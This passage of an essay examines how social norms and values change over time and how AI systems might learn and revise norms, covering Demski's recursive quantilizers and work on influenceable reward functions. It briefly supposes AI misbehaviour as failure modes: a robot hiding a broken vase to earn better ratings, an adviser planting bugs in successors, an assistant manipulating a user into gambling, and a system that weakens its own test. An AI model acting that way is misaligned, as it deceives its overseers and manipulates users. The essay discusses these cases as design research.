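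Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate). The researchers could compare 12 behaviours in 10 situations across the two periods, and their main comparison covers 22 societies. What people accepted and disapproved of changed little over the twenty years. The table gives the seven behaviours with the clearest results, along with talking, which barely changed.

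| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Share of societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to headphones | +0.48 | 95% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86% |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 91% |
| Talking | −0.02 | 45% |
| Laughing | −0.19 | 41% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 14% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18% |

The twelve behaviours shifted by an average of about 0.21 points in either direction, or 4 per cent of the scale's range. Each behaviour's figure is an average over ten situations, so larger changes in particular situations may have cancelled out. But the small changes were consistent across societies. Crying, for example, became more acceptable in all 22.

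Norms tightened for vulgar acts as well as inconsiderate ones, although Eriksson and colleagues had expected people to become more tolerant of vulgarity as societies became more individualistic. The researchers suggest that people may now see vulgarity as a way of offending others. Cursing doesn't fit this explanation well, since its average rating rose slightly.

Societies differed more than they had changed over time. The researchers scored each society on how much its people prioritized care, fairness and liberty over loyalty, authority and purity. Scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden, and each additional point was associated with acceptability ratings about 0.28 points higher. On that basis, Swedes would rate the average act about 0.9 points more acceptable than Ethiopians.

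Yet people in different societies largely agreed about what was wrong with an act. They considered it vulgar to kiss during a job interview, inconsiderate to laugh out loud in a library, and senseless to read a newspaper at the movies. When the researchers divided the societies into a more and a less individualistic half, the two halves' views of which acts were vulgar correlated at 0.96. These shared objections may be a better candidate for a common core of human norms than rules about particular acts. They would help a robot understand a complaint, though it would still have to learn how much the complaint mattered locally.

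The survey probably misses some of the fastest changes. Researchers can only measure change on questions that were asked before, and Eriksson and colleagues had to add mobile phones to the list themselves. Comparing two dates also misses norms that changed and then changed back, as mask-wearing norms did around the COVID pandemic. Local ethics rules kept questions about kissing out of the survey in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, where the answers might have been among the most distinctive.

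### Contested values over forty years

People's views on contested moral questions have moved further. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. They put the answers to 40 questions on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them within each country, and calculated how widely the country averages were spread.

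The spread increased for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 per cent for euthanasia, and 42 per cent for the importance of obedience in children. Between each country's first and last surveys, the average rating of divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74 in Australia but only from 0.10 to 0.15 in Pakistan. The share of people who considered obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

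If every country's average rose by 0.2, the spread between countries would stay the same, so Jackson and Medvedev also looked at the averages themselves. On the seven questions that had diverged most, people in Europe, the Americas and Oceania had become steadily more permissive, while average views in Asia and Africa had stayed about the same. *Emancipating Sexuality*, which uses the same survey for 1981 to 2008, also reports rising support for "emancipative" values, which put individual freedom ahead of obedience to the group. The same trend appeared in the surveys of 2011 to 2014.

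Some differences between countries have narrowed. In 2000, 19 per cent of people in Hong Kong and 53 per cent of Canadians named responsibility as an important quality in a child. About twenty years later the figures were 52 and 47 per cent, so the gap shrank from 34 points to 5. Neighbouring countries also became more alike. Averaged over all 40 questions, a country's distance from the global midpoint grew by only about 0.003 per round of the survey, or roughly 0.02 over the whole period. Among 33 countries with data from three decades, values diverged between the 1990s and the 2000s but did not diverge further in the 2010s.

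These results are evidence against the idea that trade, travel and rising incomes are enough to make people agree. They have little bearing on Yudkowsky's proposal, which is about agreement under ideal conditions.

### Whether people change or generations do

A society's average view can change without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 80 per cent of older people and 40 per cent of younger people object to divorce. If the two groups are the same size, 60 per cent of the population objects. If the older group later makes up a fifth of the population, the figure drops to 48 per cent (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40).

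The World Values Survey samples new people each round, so it cannot easily separate this from individual change, but panel studies can because they return to the same people. In a 2020 study, the sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey examined 183 attitudes and behaviours using US General Social Survey panels from 2006 to 2014. They concluded that most changes in people's answers were temporary or were measurement errors. Lasting change was somewhat more common among the young and on prominent public issues.

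That pattern is consistent with many people forming their views early and keeping them, though a few years of interviews could miss slow change. If they do, a robot that learned its owner's views when she was thirty might still be right about them when she is seventy, but quite wrong about what her grandchildren's friends expect of a guest.

### How quickly a convention can tip

Generations take decades to replace one another, but some conventions change much faster. In Lewis's driving game, a person who switches alone is worse off. But if enough people switch together, others start to gain by joining them, and this can take well under half the population.

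Suppose people meet in random pairs and greet each other with a handshake or a bow. Each person remembers her last twelve partners and uses whichever greeting most of them used, tossing a coin to break a tie. Everyone shakes hands until some campaigners start bowing every time.

If campaigners make up 20 per cent of a large population, an ordinary person initially has about a 1.2 per cent chance of bowing at a given meeting. When she does bow, other people become slightly more likely to bow, but the effect soon levels off, with fewer than 2 per cent of ordinary people bowing. If campaigners make up 25 per cent, the initial chance is about 3.4 per cent, which is enough for bowing to keep spreading until everyone does it.

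Damon Centola and colleagues found a threshold of about this size in an experiment published in 2018. They put people into ten online groups of 20 to 30 and paid pairs for giving the same name to a picture. Once a group had settled on a name, accomplices of the researchers began to insist on a different one. The new name took over only when the accomplices made up about a quarter of the group or more. In an earlier experiment, Centola and Andrea Baronchelli had shown that groups could settle on a shared name just by meeting in pairs, with no one coordinating them.

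A convention can look stable even when it is close to its threshold. If 20 per cent of people campaigned against handshakes, an observer would still see nearly everybody else shaking hands year after year, and would have no reason to expect that a few more campaigners would end the practice. So a long record of conformity is weaker evidence that a convention will last than it seems.

But the participants had used their names for only a short time and had little reason to defend them. People resist change more when a norm benefits them or when others punish them for breaking it. Foot-binding in China lasted for centuries partly because a family that stopped alone could ruin its daughter's chances of marriage. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, reformers founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound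 feet. These promises let families stop together, and the practice collapsed in much of China within a few decades.

### What people say and what they enforce

Surveys record people's stated judgements, but a norm also depends on what people do when someone breaks it. Respondents to the World Values Survey say whether they themselves consider divorce justifiable. A woman may say it is and still join her neighbours in avoiding a divorced man, because she expects them to avoid her if she doesn't. Eriksson and colleagues asked about appropriateness, which is closer to a shared standard, but they didn't analyse how people enforce it.

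General statements of principle are a poor guide to conduct too. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* compared people's scores on moral questionnaires with behaviour such as volunteering, eating meat and complying with rules. The links were weak in the part of the research that used a questionnaire based on the seven cooperative values. The authors acknowledge that their shortened scales were not very reliable, which may partly explain the weak links.

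Observing behaviour instead would not solve the problem. In Brennan's swimming-pool example, researchers would find the norm with a survey but miss it if they only recorded conduct. A survey would be less reliable in a country where people are afraid to criticise an official norm that most of them privately reject. The long-term data are therefore better evidence of what people are willing to endorse than of which norms governed them.

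### Whether abstract norms outlast local ones

If norms come in layers, as Marmor's distinction between deep and surface conventions suggests, general norms should persist while their local forms change. Some evidence fits this prediction. Very different societies approve of helping relatives and respecting property, and people around the world recognise the same kinds of objection to a rude act. Chinese parents also still wanted good marriages for their daughters after foot-binding ended.

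The surveys fit less well with the idea that surface conventions change while deeper norms stay the same. Rules about eating on a bus or reading in a park hardly changed in twenty years, though they look like typical surface conventions. Even the largest average shift, for crying, was only about 11 per cent of the scale. Over a similar period, Canadians' average view of whether homosexuality is justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74, or 25 per cent of the scale. The comparison is rough, because Canada is a single country that Jackson and Medvedev chose to illustrate divergence. Still, the beliefs that changed most were about sex, family and obedience, which are not superficial matters.

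Slavery is a harder case for the layered view. It existed in many parts of the world for thousands of years, and philosophers and religious authorities defended it. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law to end slavery in most of its empire in 1833. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, Brazil in 1888 and Mauritania in 1981. People still force others to work, but no country's law now openly permits one person to own another. An observer in 1700 who judged how deep a norm was by its age and how widely it had spread would probably have put the acceptance of slavery in the bottom layer.

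A defender of the layered view could reply that respect for property survived abolition and only the list of things people could own changed. Curry and colleagues note that societies varied in who could own what, including whether people could own each other. Their coders could have given the American South the same mark for property in 1850 and in 1900. But a system that had learned to respect property in Virginia in 1850 would have returned a runaway to the man who claimed to own her. If the lasting norm is compatible with both slavery and its abolition, it gives very little guidance.

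A more informative reply is that people have always felt bound to treat members of their own community decently, and that abolitionists persuaded them to count more people as members. This may well be part of the explanation, but one can find some continuity behind almost any moral change by describing the older norm broadly enough afterward. To test the layered view, researchers would have to say in advance which norm they expect to last and what would count as losing it.

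A norm could pass this test and still be bad. Smith and Kurzban object that moral rules often leave people worse off, and that people favour the versions that benefit themselves. The 60-society study recorded what people approved of, not whether they were right to approve of it. A Virginian who helped catch a runaway could have been showing loyalty to his neighbours, obedience to the authorities and respect for property, all of which are on the list of seven.

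## How a system could revise the values it has learned

A system that learned its values in Virginia in 1850 would have needed some way to discover that they were wrong. More observation of that society would not have provided one, and neither would respect for property, because the law treated enslaved people as property. If any norm may be mistaken, including the norms a system uses to judge other norms, the system has to learn without treating any norm as certain.

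The AI safety researcher Abram Demski took up this problem in 2020, in *Learning Normativity*. By normativity he means correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should". He distinguishes learning normativity from value learning because norms result from complex negotiations between people and may not maximise any set of values. He also distinguishes it from imitation, because people often fail to do what they should.

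Demski's main example is language. Children hear plenty of mistakes and mostly learn not to repeat them. Adults can usually tell whether a sentence is correct, but they can't state all the rules of grammar, and the rules they can state have exceptions. What people say, how they judge each other's sentences and the rules they teach are evidence about correct English, but none of them defines it. Nearly everyone learns a language anyway, so Demski thinks machines might learn norms from similarly imperfect evidence.

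### Feedback that may be wrong

Demski's first requirement is that a system never treat any piece of feedback as perfect. Teachers make mistakes, dictionaries contain misprints, and people press the wrong button. A person should therefore be able to give a system evidence without making that evidence final.

He discusses two ways of doing this. Suppose a robot assigns a 10 per cent probability to a mug being dirty, and its owner says from across the room that the mug looks dirty. In a Jeffrey update, she tells the robot what its new probability should be, perhaps 90 per cent. With virtual evidence, she gives only the strength of her evidence, for example that she would be nine times as likely to say this if the mug were dirty than if it were clean. The odds that it is dirty then rise from 1:9 to 1:1, a probability of 50 per cent. Virtual evidence is easier for her to give, because she doesn't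 need to know what the robot has already seen. Either way, the robot can still revise the probability when it picks the mug up.

A system should also be able to revise its interpretation of past feedback. Demski points out that "weird" often means "unusual" but sometimes means "bad", and that a person's ratings might be less reliable just before lunch. Suppose the owner has called forty of the robot's flower arrangements weird, and the robot has labeled them all failures. It then detects that she shows most of them to visitors. It should reread her forty comments, which it can do only if it stored them along with the labels.

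### Finite feedback for endless levels

To choose between readings of "weird", the robot needs some way of scoring them. In machine learning this is the job of a loss function, a formula for how badly a learner is doing, which training tries to reduce. Somebody has to write the formula, and they may get it wrong. If they have the system learn the formula instead, they have to specify how it should learn, and so on:

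- At the first level, the robot decides whether to wash the mug.
- At the second, it decides whether its owner's sigh meant that she wanted the mug washed.
- At the third, it decides how much to trust sighs compared with words.
- At the fourth, it decides how to find out which kinds of evidence deserve trust.

Demski thinks each step back helps, because people can usually give a rough formula and some useful feedback at the new level. But he expects that no formula at any level will be good enough to optimise without reservation, so he wants the system to learn at every level, however many there are.

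People can't give feedback at infinitely many levels, so he proposes that a single learner handle them all and carry lessons from one to another. For example, the robot might learn from its owner's ratings that she judges hastily when she is tired. It could apply the same lesson to her advice on how to interpret ratings and on when to take advice. One correction would then apply at levels that nobody had discussed, much as the rule "add 2" applies to numbers that no pupil has written down.

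But feedback on five levels is consistent with any behaviour at the sixth, just as past sums are consistent with both plus and quus. Demski would have the system choose among these behaviours partly by preferring simple explanations. He accepts that simplicity is not enough, as Mindermann and Armstrong showed, and that the system will need other information from people. A finite amount of feedback can therefore cover an infinite hierarchy only if the system already tends to generalise roughly as people would.

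Demski also wants people to be able to criticise how a system reached an answer. Suppose the robot gets better ratings by hiding the vase it broke. The ratings would not reveal this, but someone who could inspect its reasoning might object to the plan. A designer could add a separate component to check the reasoning, but then nobody could correct that component in the same way. Demski wants the whole process to be open to criticism, including the parts that respond to criticism. This would require much better tools for inspecting a system's reasoning. The system would also have to start out fairly benign, because it would have to interpret the criticism.

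In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski presents these requirements as a way to recover from human error. A designer who writes a loss function usually means that "good things are roughly in this direction", but a machine will treat the formula as exact. Learning at every level would let people correct such mistakes wherever they made them.

### Recursive quantilizers

Demski sketched a design based on quantilizers to show that the requirements might be compatible. A quantilizer starts with a set of actions that are very likely to be safe, such as things people ordinarily do, and picks at random from those that rank highest. It doesn't just take the top-ranked action, because that action may rank first only because of errors in the ranking.

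Suppose one in 1,000 of the ways people tidy a room would be a disaster. A robot that picks at random from the highest-ranked tenth has at most a 1 per cent chance of disaster (0.001 ÷ 0.1), even if the ranking puts every disaster at the top. If the robot picks from the highest-ranked thousandth, the limit rises to 100 per cent.

A quantilizer needs a ranking and a safe set, and Demski wanted the system to learn those too. In the version he set out in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, it chooses among question-answering systems, which one can think of as advisers. An adviser can say whether to wash the mug, but it can also say how to rank advisers and which advisers are safe to choose from. The process has three steps:

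1. People provide a ranking of advisers and a safe set to choose from, and the system picks at random from near the top.
2. The system draws two of the resulting advisers. It takes a new ranking from one and a new safe set from the other, and picks again.
3. It repeats the second step until another round makes no difference.

No adviser ranks itself, so others have a chance to catch its mistakes. The first round takes human feedback literally, while later rounds can interpret it. If the owner says never to touch her papers, the first round excludes advisers that would touch them. Later advisers might work out that she would want the papers moved if the sink overflowed. Demski admits a tension here, since a system that can reinterpret anything can explain away every complaint. His solution is to have the literal reading shape the starting point every time.

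This version fixed two faults in his first one. In the first version, feedback changed the system permanently, so a better understanding of what people meant could not alter the effect of their earlier feedback. A harmful adviser in the first round could also have planted subtle bugs in its successors and then disappeared, leaving nothing for people to correct.

Demski also had serious doubts about the new version. Each round uses the previous round's output, so the risks can multiply. In the tidying example, the upper limit on the chance of disaster rises from 1 per cent after one round to 10 per cent after two and 100 per cent after three. The total risk could stay low if advisers improved quickly enough at spotting disasters. For example, if the first round added a risk of 1 per cent and each later round added half as much as the one before, the total would never exceed 2 per cent. But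 Demski had no argument that advisers would improve at anything like this rate.

He also worried about drift. An adviser with slightly bad values would choose worse advisers, who would choose worse ones still, and the process might not correct this. Many different value systems could each be consistent enough that an adviser who held one would approve of it, and the process might settle on any of them. He suspected that quantilizers were the wrong place to start, and he explored other approaches in his series of posts *Pointing at Normativity*.

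### Objections and replies

In a 2021 review, Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman dispute the example of language. Newspapers and novels have different standards, and so do different kinds of novel. There is no single ideal of correct usage for a system to approach, even if it outdoes people at many kinds of writing. Demski could accept this and have the system learn a standard for each context. But then it would be harder to say that a community had corrected a mistake when it changed its standards.

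The reviewers also argue that Demski's proposals leave the regress unsolved. Learning what people really mean by their feedback restates the problem, because the system would have to learn this from more feedback. If the system applies one principle at every level, such as preferring simple explanations, it has no way to check whether it is applying that principle well. If it criticises itself, the result will depend heavily on where it starts, and two systems that examine themselves equally carefully may reach different conclusions. The reviewers did not think this was fatal, since Demski was describing open problems, not claiming to solve them.

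The point about starting positions seems right, and it limits what any plan of this kind can achieve. A system can be willing to revise any of its norms, but it always has to rely on other norms to do so. The norms it starts with may therefore matter long after it has replaced most of them.

The *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, raised other objections in an exchange with Demski, including that people may be poor at giving feedback on abstract questions about how to learn. Demski replied that his system should be able to use feedback at any level but would not need it at every level. People who can't keep six levels in mind could still teach the system what better reasoning looks like, he said, and it could try to work out what they would say if they had better memories.

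The newsletter's writer also feared that the first pieces of feedback would determine how the system read all the rest, so an early mistake might be permanent. But if the order made no difference, he couldn't see how the system's interpretation would improve. Demski answered that people could restart the training whenever they had new feedback. The first round would use all the feedback they had ever given, and later rounds would reinterpret all of it. Demski acknowledged that doing this every time would take far too many resources, and offered it as an ideal to approximate. The writer was not fully persuaded, and they left the point unresolved.

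Demski and the critic disagreed most about whether the project was necessary. The critic thought a reasonable fixed method of interpreting feedback might be enough, as long as people could notice when it stopped working and fix it before building anything more powerful. Demski expected any fixed method to fail eventually. For example, a very capable system that relied on the standard choice model would treat the most common choice as the best one, even when most people make the same mistake, as they do on many puzzles in psychology experiments. Both positions depend on people noticing that something has gone wrong, which is harder with a moral error that most of them share than with a mistake in arithmetic.

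### Choosing without a correct answer

Other theories describe how to make decisions without assuming that there is a correct set of values to find. Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms's work on utilitarianism starts from the difficulty of comparing how much things matter to different people. Suppose Alice wants the robot to vacuum before breakfast and Bob wants to sleep. Each thinks the decision matters twice as much to them as to the other. No measurement can show who is right, because each is using a private scale.

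In their model, people who disagree make concessions until they agree on a ratio. The robot vacuums if Alice and Bob settle on 1.2 and waits if they settle on 0.9. Either result is a convention, since they could have reached the other. They can renegotiate later and change the robot's instructions, but nothing in the model makes the new arrangement better than the old one. The model also doesn't require the agreement to be moral, so two thieves could use the same procedure to divide up a burglary.

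The philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers a single person whose values change. He recommends taking a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves would want. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to keep the piano she used to play:

| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Equal weights | Weights of 20, 60 and 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of keeping the piano | 9 | 3 | 4 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
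| Value of selling it | 1 | 7 | 6 | 4.7 | 5.6 |

She keeps the piano if all three selves count equally and sells it if her present self counts for more. Pettigrew gives no formula for the weights. He suggests giving a past self more weight if it made sacrifices for the present one, so ten years of daily practice would favour keeping the piano. A future self should count for more if it will share more of her present beliefs and hopes.

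This method would stop a robot from discarding everything its owner used to care about as soon as her mood changed. But it gives weight to a future self even if that self's values are cruel. A robot that can influence her future values could also use that influence to change the result.

Of the three designs, only Demski's has a built-in test of improvement, because each round of advisers must satisfy the standards of the previous round. The test is only as reliable as those standards, but a system with no such test can adapt to new values without checking whether they are better.

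### Telling correction from drift

Suppose a system tracks how many people in a town approve of serving meat at public dinners. For years the figure has been 80 per cent. It then falls to 50 per cent and stays there. After each survey, the system moves its estimate some fraction of the way towards the new figure:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (survey result − old estimate)

A fast learner might have a rate of 0.5 and a slow one a rate of 0.05. Both start at 0.8.

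| | Rate 0.5 | Rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| After one survey at 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.785 |
| After two | 0.575 | 0.77 |
| After three | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Surveys needed to come within 0.05 of the new figure | 3 | 35 |

There are good statistical reasons for choosing either rate. If each survey covers 100 people, chance alone will typically move the result by about 5 percentage points. This will make the fast learner's estimate vary by about 3 points and the slow learner's by less than 1. A designer should choose a low rate if they expect noisy surveys and gradual change, and a high rate if they expect sudden changes.

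Neither rate reflects why approval fell. The townspeople may have visited a slaughterhouse and concluded that they had been ignoring the suffering of animals. Meat may have gone out of fashion. Or a company that sells meat substitutes may have flooded the town's online forums with fake residents. The surveys could be identical in all three cases, and each learner would then make the same estimates whatever the cause. The slow learner will misadvise people for years if they changed their minds for good reasons, while the fast learner will have helped the company if it deceived them.

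Waiting for more surveys may not settle the matter. Suppose approval returns to 80 per cent after the third low result. Three surveys later, the fast learner's estimate is 0.77 and the slow learner's is 0.76. The recovery could mean that a fashion had passed, or that people had found it inconvenient to act on what they had learned.

To distinguish these cases, a system needs evidence about how people changed their minds. It could tell a random half of the residents about the invented accounts. If 70 per cent of them then approved of serving meat, compared with 50 per cent of the rest, the deception would probably explain much of the fall. This would not be conclusive, because some people might approve again out of annoyance with the company, even if its claims about slaughterhouses were true. The system could also check those claims and find out whether people who already knew the facts had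 also changed their views.

These tests use norms about persuasion, for example that it is legitimate to influence people with true information but not with fake neighbours. Demski's feedback on reasoning would be one way to teach a system these norms. But people can disagree about persuasion as much as about meat, and a long campaign could change their views on both.

Demski faced a version of this question when a reader suggested that grammar can't be reduced to exact rules because usage keeps changing. Demski replied that the rules would be hard to state even if English never changed, and that people who reflected on proper usage would probably agree that a language ought to adapt. A learner that kept correcting its idea of good English would therefore also produce a changing language, and an observer might describe the same history as correction or as evolution. Which description is right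 hardly matters for English, but it matters a great deal for norms about whether people may own other people.

### Systems that change what they are learning

The system itself may be one of the causes of the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adapts the standard mathematical model of decision-making to allow for this. In the standard model, called a Markov decision process, an agent's actions lead from one situation to another, and a fixed reward function scores each step. The paper replaces the fixed function with a family of functions R_θ, where θ (theta) stands for the person's current preferences. The person's θ can change, and the AI's actions can influence it. Two versions of a person may therefore score the same step differently:

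R_θ(s, a, s′) ≠ R_θ′(s, a, s′)

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the action, and *s′* the situation that follows.

Suppose a man spends his evenings reading, which he values at 5 an evening, and would value online betting at 1. An assistant could coax him into betting. After one evening he would be hooked, and would value betting at 8 and reading at 1. The assistant's best choice over the next ten evenings depends on whether it uses his current preferences or the ones he would have once hooked.

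| Preferences used to score the ten evenings | If he keeps reading | If the assistant gets him betting |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has on each evening | 50 | 73 |
| Those he ends up with | 50 | 80 |
| Those he started with | 50 | 10 |

An assistant that tried to satisfy his preferences as they were each evening would have a reason to turn him into a gambler, and so would one that tried to please the man he became. Using the preferences he started with avoids this. But if he had started as a gambler and was coming to prefer books without the assistant's influence, an assistant following the same rule would keep him betting. It could instead act only when his old and new preferences agreed, but they disagree about every evening in the example, so it would never act.

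The paper compares eight natural definitions of alignment and finds that each either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. It also shows that existing alignment methods can systematically reward questionable influence when preferences change. These findings are a strong reason to doubt that a better formula for adding up preferences will solve the problem by itself. Designers may also need to restrict how a system influences people, for example by forbidding it to hide what it is doing.

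A person's old and new preferences can conflict even when no one has done anything wrong. The philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue that people can make choices that transform what they most deeply value. A banker who gives up her career to become a nun may no longer want most of what she used to work for. She would once have seen this change as a loss, but now considers it the best thing she ever did. A system that held her to her old values would have obstructed her, but if it accepted any new values, it could not protect her from a cult.

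Tubert and Tiehen also apply the argument to AI. They think that human-like intelligence requires a similar capacity to remake one's own values, and that no one could guarantee that a machine with this capacity would keep the values people gave it. Some forms of high intelligence may not need this capacity. But Tubert and Tiehen identify a real risk in building a system that can revise its values without limit, because the freedom that would let it reject the values of Virginia in 1850 could also let it abandon values that people were right to hold.

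### Feedback loops that preserve old opinions

AI systems can also prevent changes that would otherwise happen. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users, and then learn from what those users write. It hypothesizes that this loop reinforces existing beliefs, reduces the diversity of opinion, and eventually leads a population to converge on false beliefs. The paper defines lock-in as a set of ideas, values or beliefs becoming dominant and staying dominant.

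The paper states the hypothesis as a formal Bayesian model. Such a loop could mislead people who update their beliefs in a seemingly sensible way. Suppose everyone in a town thinks a false rumour is 60 per cent likely to be true, or odds of 3 to 2. A language model learns this from them and gives the same odds when they ask. If they mistake its answer for independent evidence, they multiply their odds by 1.5 and become 69 per cent confident. The model learns the new figure and repeats it. After another round they are 84 per cent confident, and after a third 96 per cent, although nobody has learned anything about the rumour.

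The paper also reports what it calls the first real-world evidence of a loop between people and language models that reinforces users' beliefs. This evidence supports only part of the hypothesis, because a loop can strengthen opinions for a while without making a whole population agree on something false, and people have other sources of information. The paper leaves open how lock-in would interact with forces that encourage people to explore new ideas.

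Norms may be more vulnerable to such a loop than factual beliefs. People can check a rumour against the facts, but a convention exists only in what people do and expect. Suppose approval of meat at public dinners has fallen to 50 per cent because people learned something, while the slow learner still estimates it at 76 per cent. Everybody in town now asks the slow learner for advice. After each survey, the townspeople move a tenth of the way towards its estimate, and it moves a twentieth of the way towards theirs. They will meet at about 67 per cent, so the slow learner will have reversed more than half of the change. Its caution will then look justified from its records, because approval did recover. The fast learner, starting from 54 per cent, would have met them at 51 per cent.

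A low rate therefore protects a system against passing fashions only while the system has little influence. Once many people depend on it, its slow updating helps keep things as they were. A high rate is also dangerous then, because anyone who can sway a few surveys can quickly change the advice that everyone receives.

### Revising some norms faster than others

If neither rate is right for every norm, an obvious remedy is to use both. A system could revise surface norms, such as dress codes and greetings, at a rate of 0.5, and deep ones, such as the norm against cruelty, at 0.05. It would have adapted almost at once when British Columbia changed the side of the road people drive on, and a few months of propaganda would hardly have changed its view of torture. The remedy fits Marmor's account of layered conventions and resembles how many countries make a constitution harder to change than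 an ordinary law.

Somebody has to decide which norms are deep. If designers decide, they face the difficulty Leibo and colleagues raised of telling local customs from shared principles. If the system asks the public, people will disagree, and those who benefit from a norm have a reason to call it deep. The same act can also belong to different layers in different places. People may take off their shoes in a house to keep the carpets clean and in a temple to show reverence.

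The system could instead learn the layers from history, by giving a low learning rate to any norm that has rarely changed. This requires no judgment about which norms are fundamental, but the system would respond most slowly when a long-standing norm collapsed. Suppose it surveyed a society every year, and approval of slavery, after centuries at 80 per cent, fell to 20 per cent and stayed there. Its estimate would take fourteen years to drop below one half with a rate of 0.05, and two years with a rate of 0.5. If the survey left out enslaved people, its results would have been wrong from the start, whatever the rate.

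Fast surface changes can also empty a deep norm of its content. A hospital might hold firmly that patients must consent to treatment, but treat the form of consent as a surface matter. A conversation with a doctor becomes a leaflet to sign, then a box to tick, then a box that is already ticked when the patient sees it. Each step looks like a minor change of procedure, and the system's estimate of support for consent stays the same. To notice the problem, the system would have to check from time to time whether the surface forms still served the deep norm's purpose. Demski's idea of sharing information between levels would help, because patients' complaints about tick boxes would then count as evidence about consent as well as about paperwork.

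When a deep norm is wrong, slow revision delays the correction, so it may be better to require stronger evidence for changing deep norms than to make every change slow. For example, a system might not change its view of cruelty because of a shift in approval alone, however long the shift lasted. It might reconsider quickly if people who had no contact with one another reached the same conclusion, their factual claims held up, and those most affected by the practice agreed. By that standard, the testimony of people who had escaped from slavery would have counted for more than decades of surveys of slave owners.

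Somebody still has to choose this standard, and it could be wrong too. A rule that gives special weight to the people a practice affects depends on a view of who counts as a person, which is what Virginia's slaveholders got wrong. Under Demski's requirement that no level be beyond correction, this rule would have to be open to correction as well. But a system that could rewrite its own test for changing deep norms could also weaken the test and then pass it. A designer can make this harder by giving people outside the system a veto over such changes, though the veto protects the deep norms only as well as those people use it.
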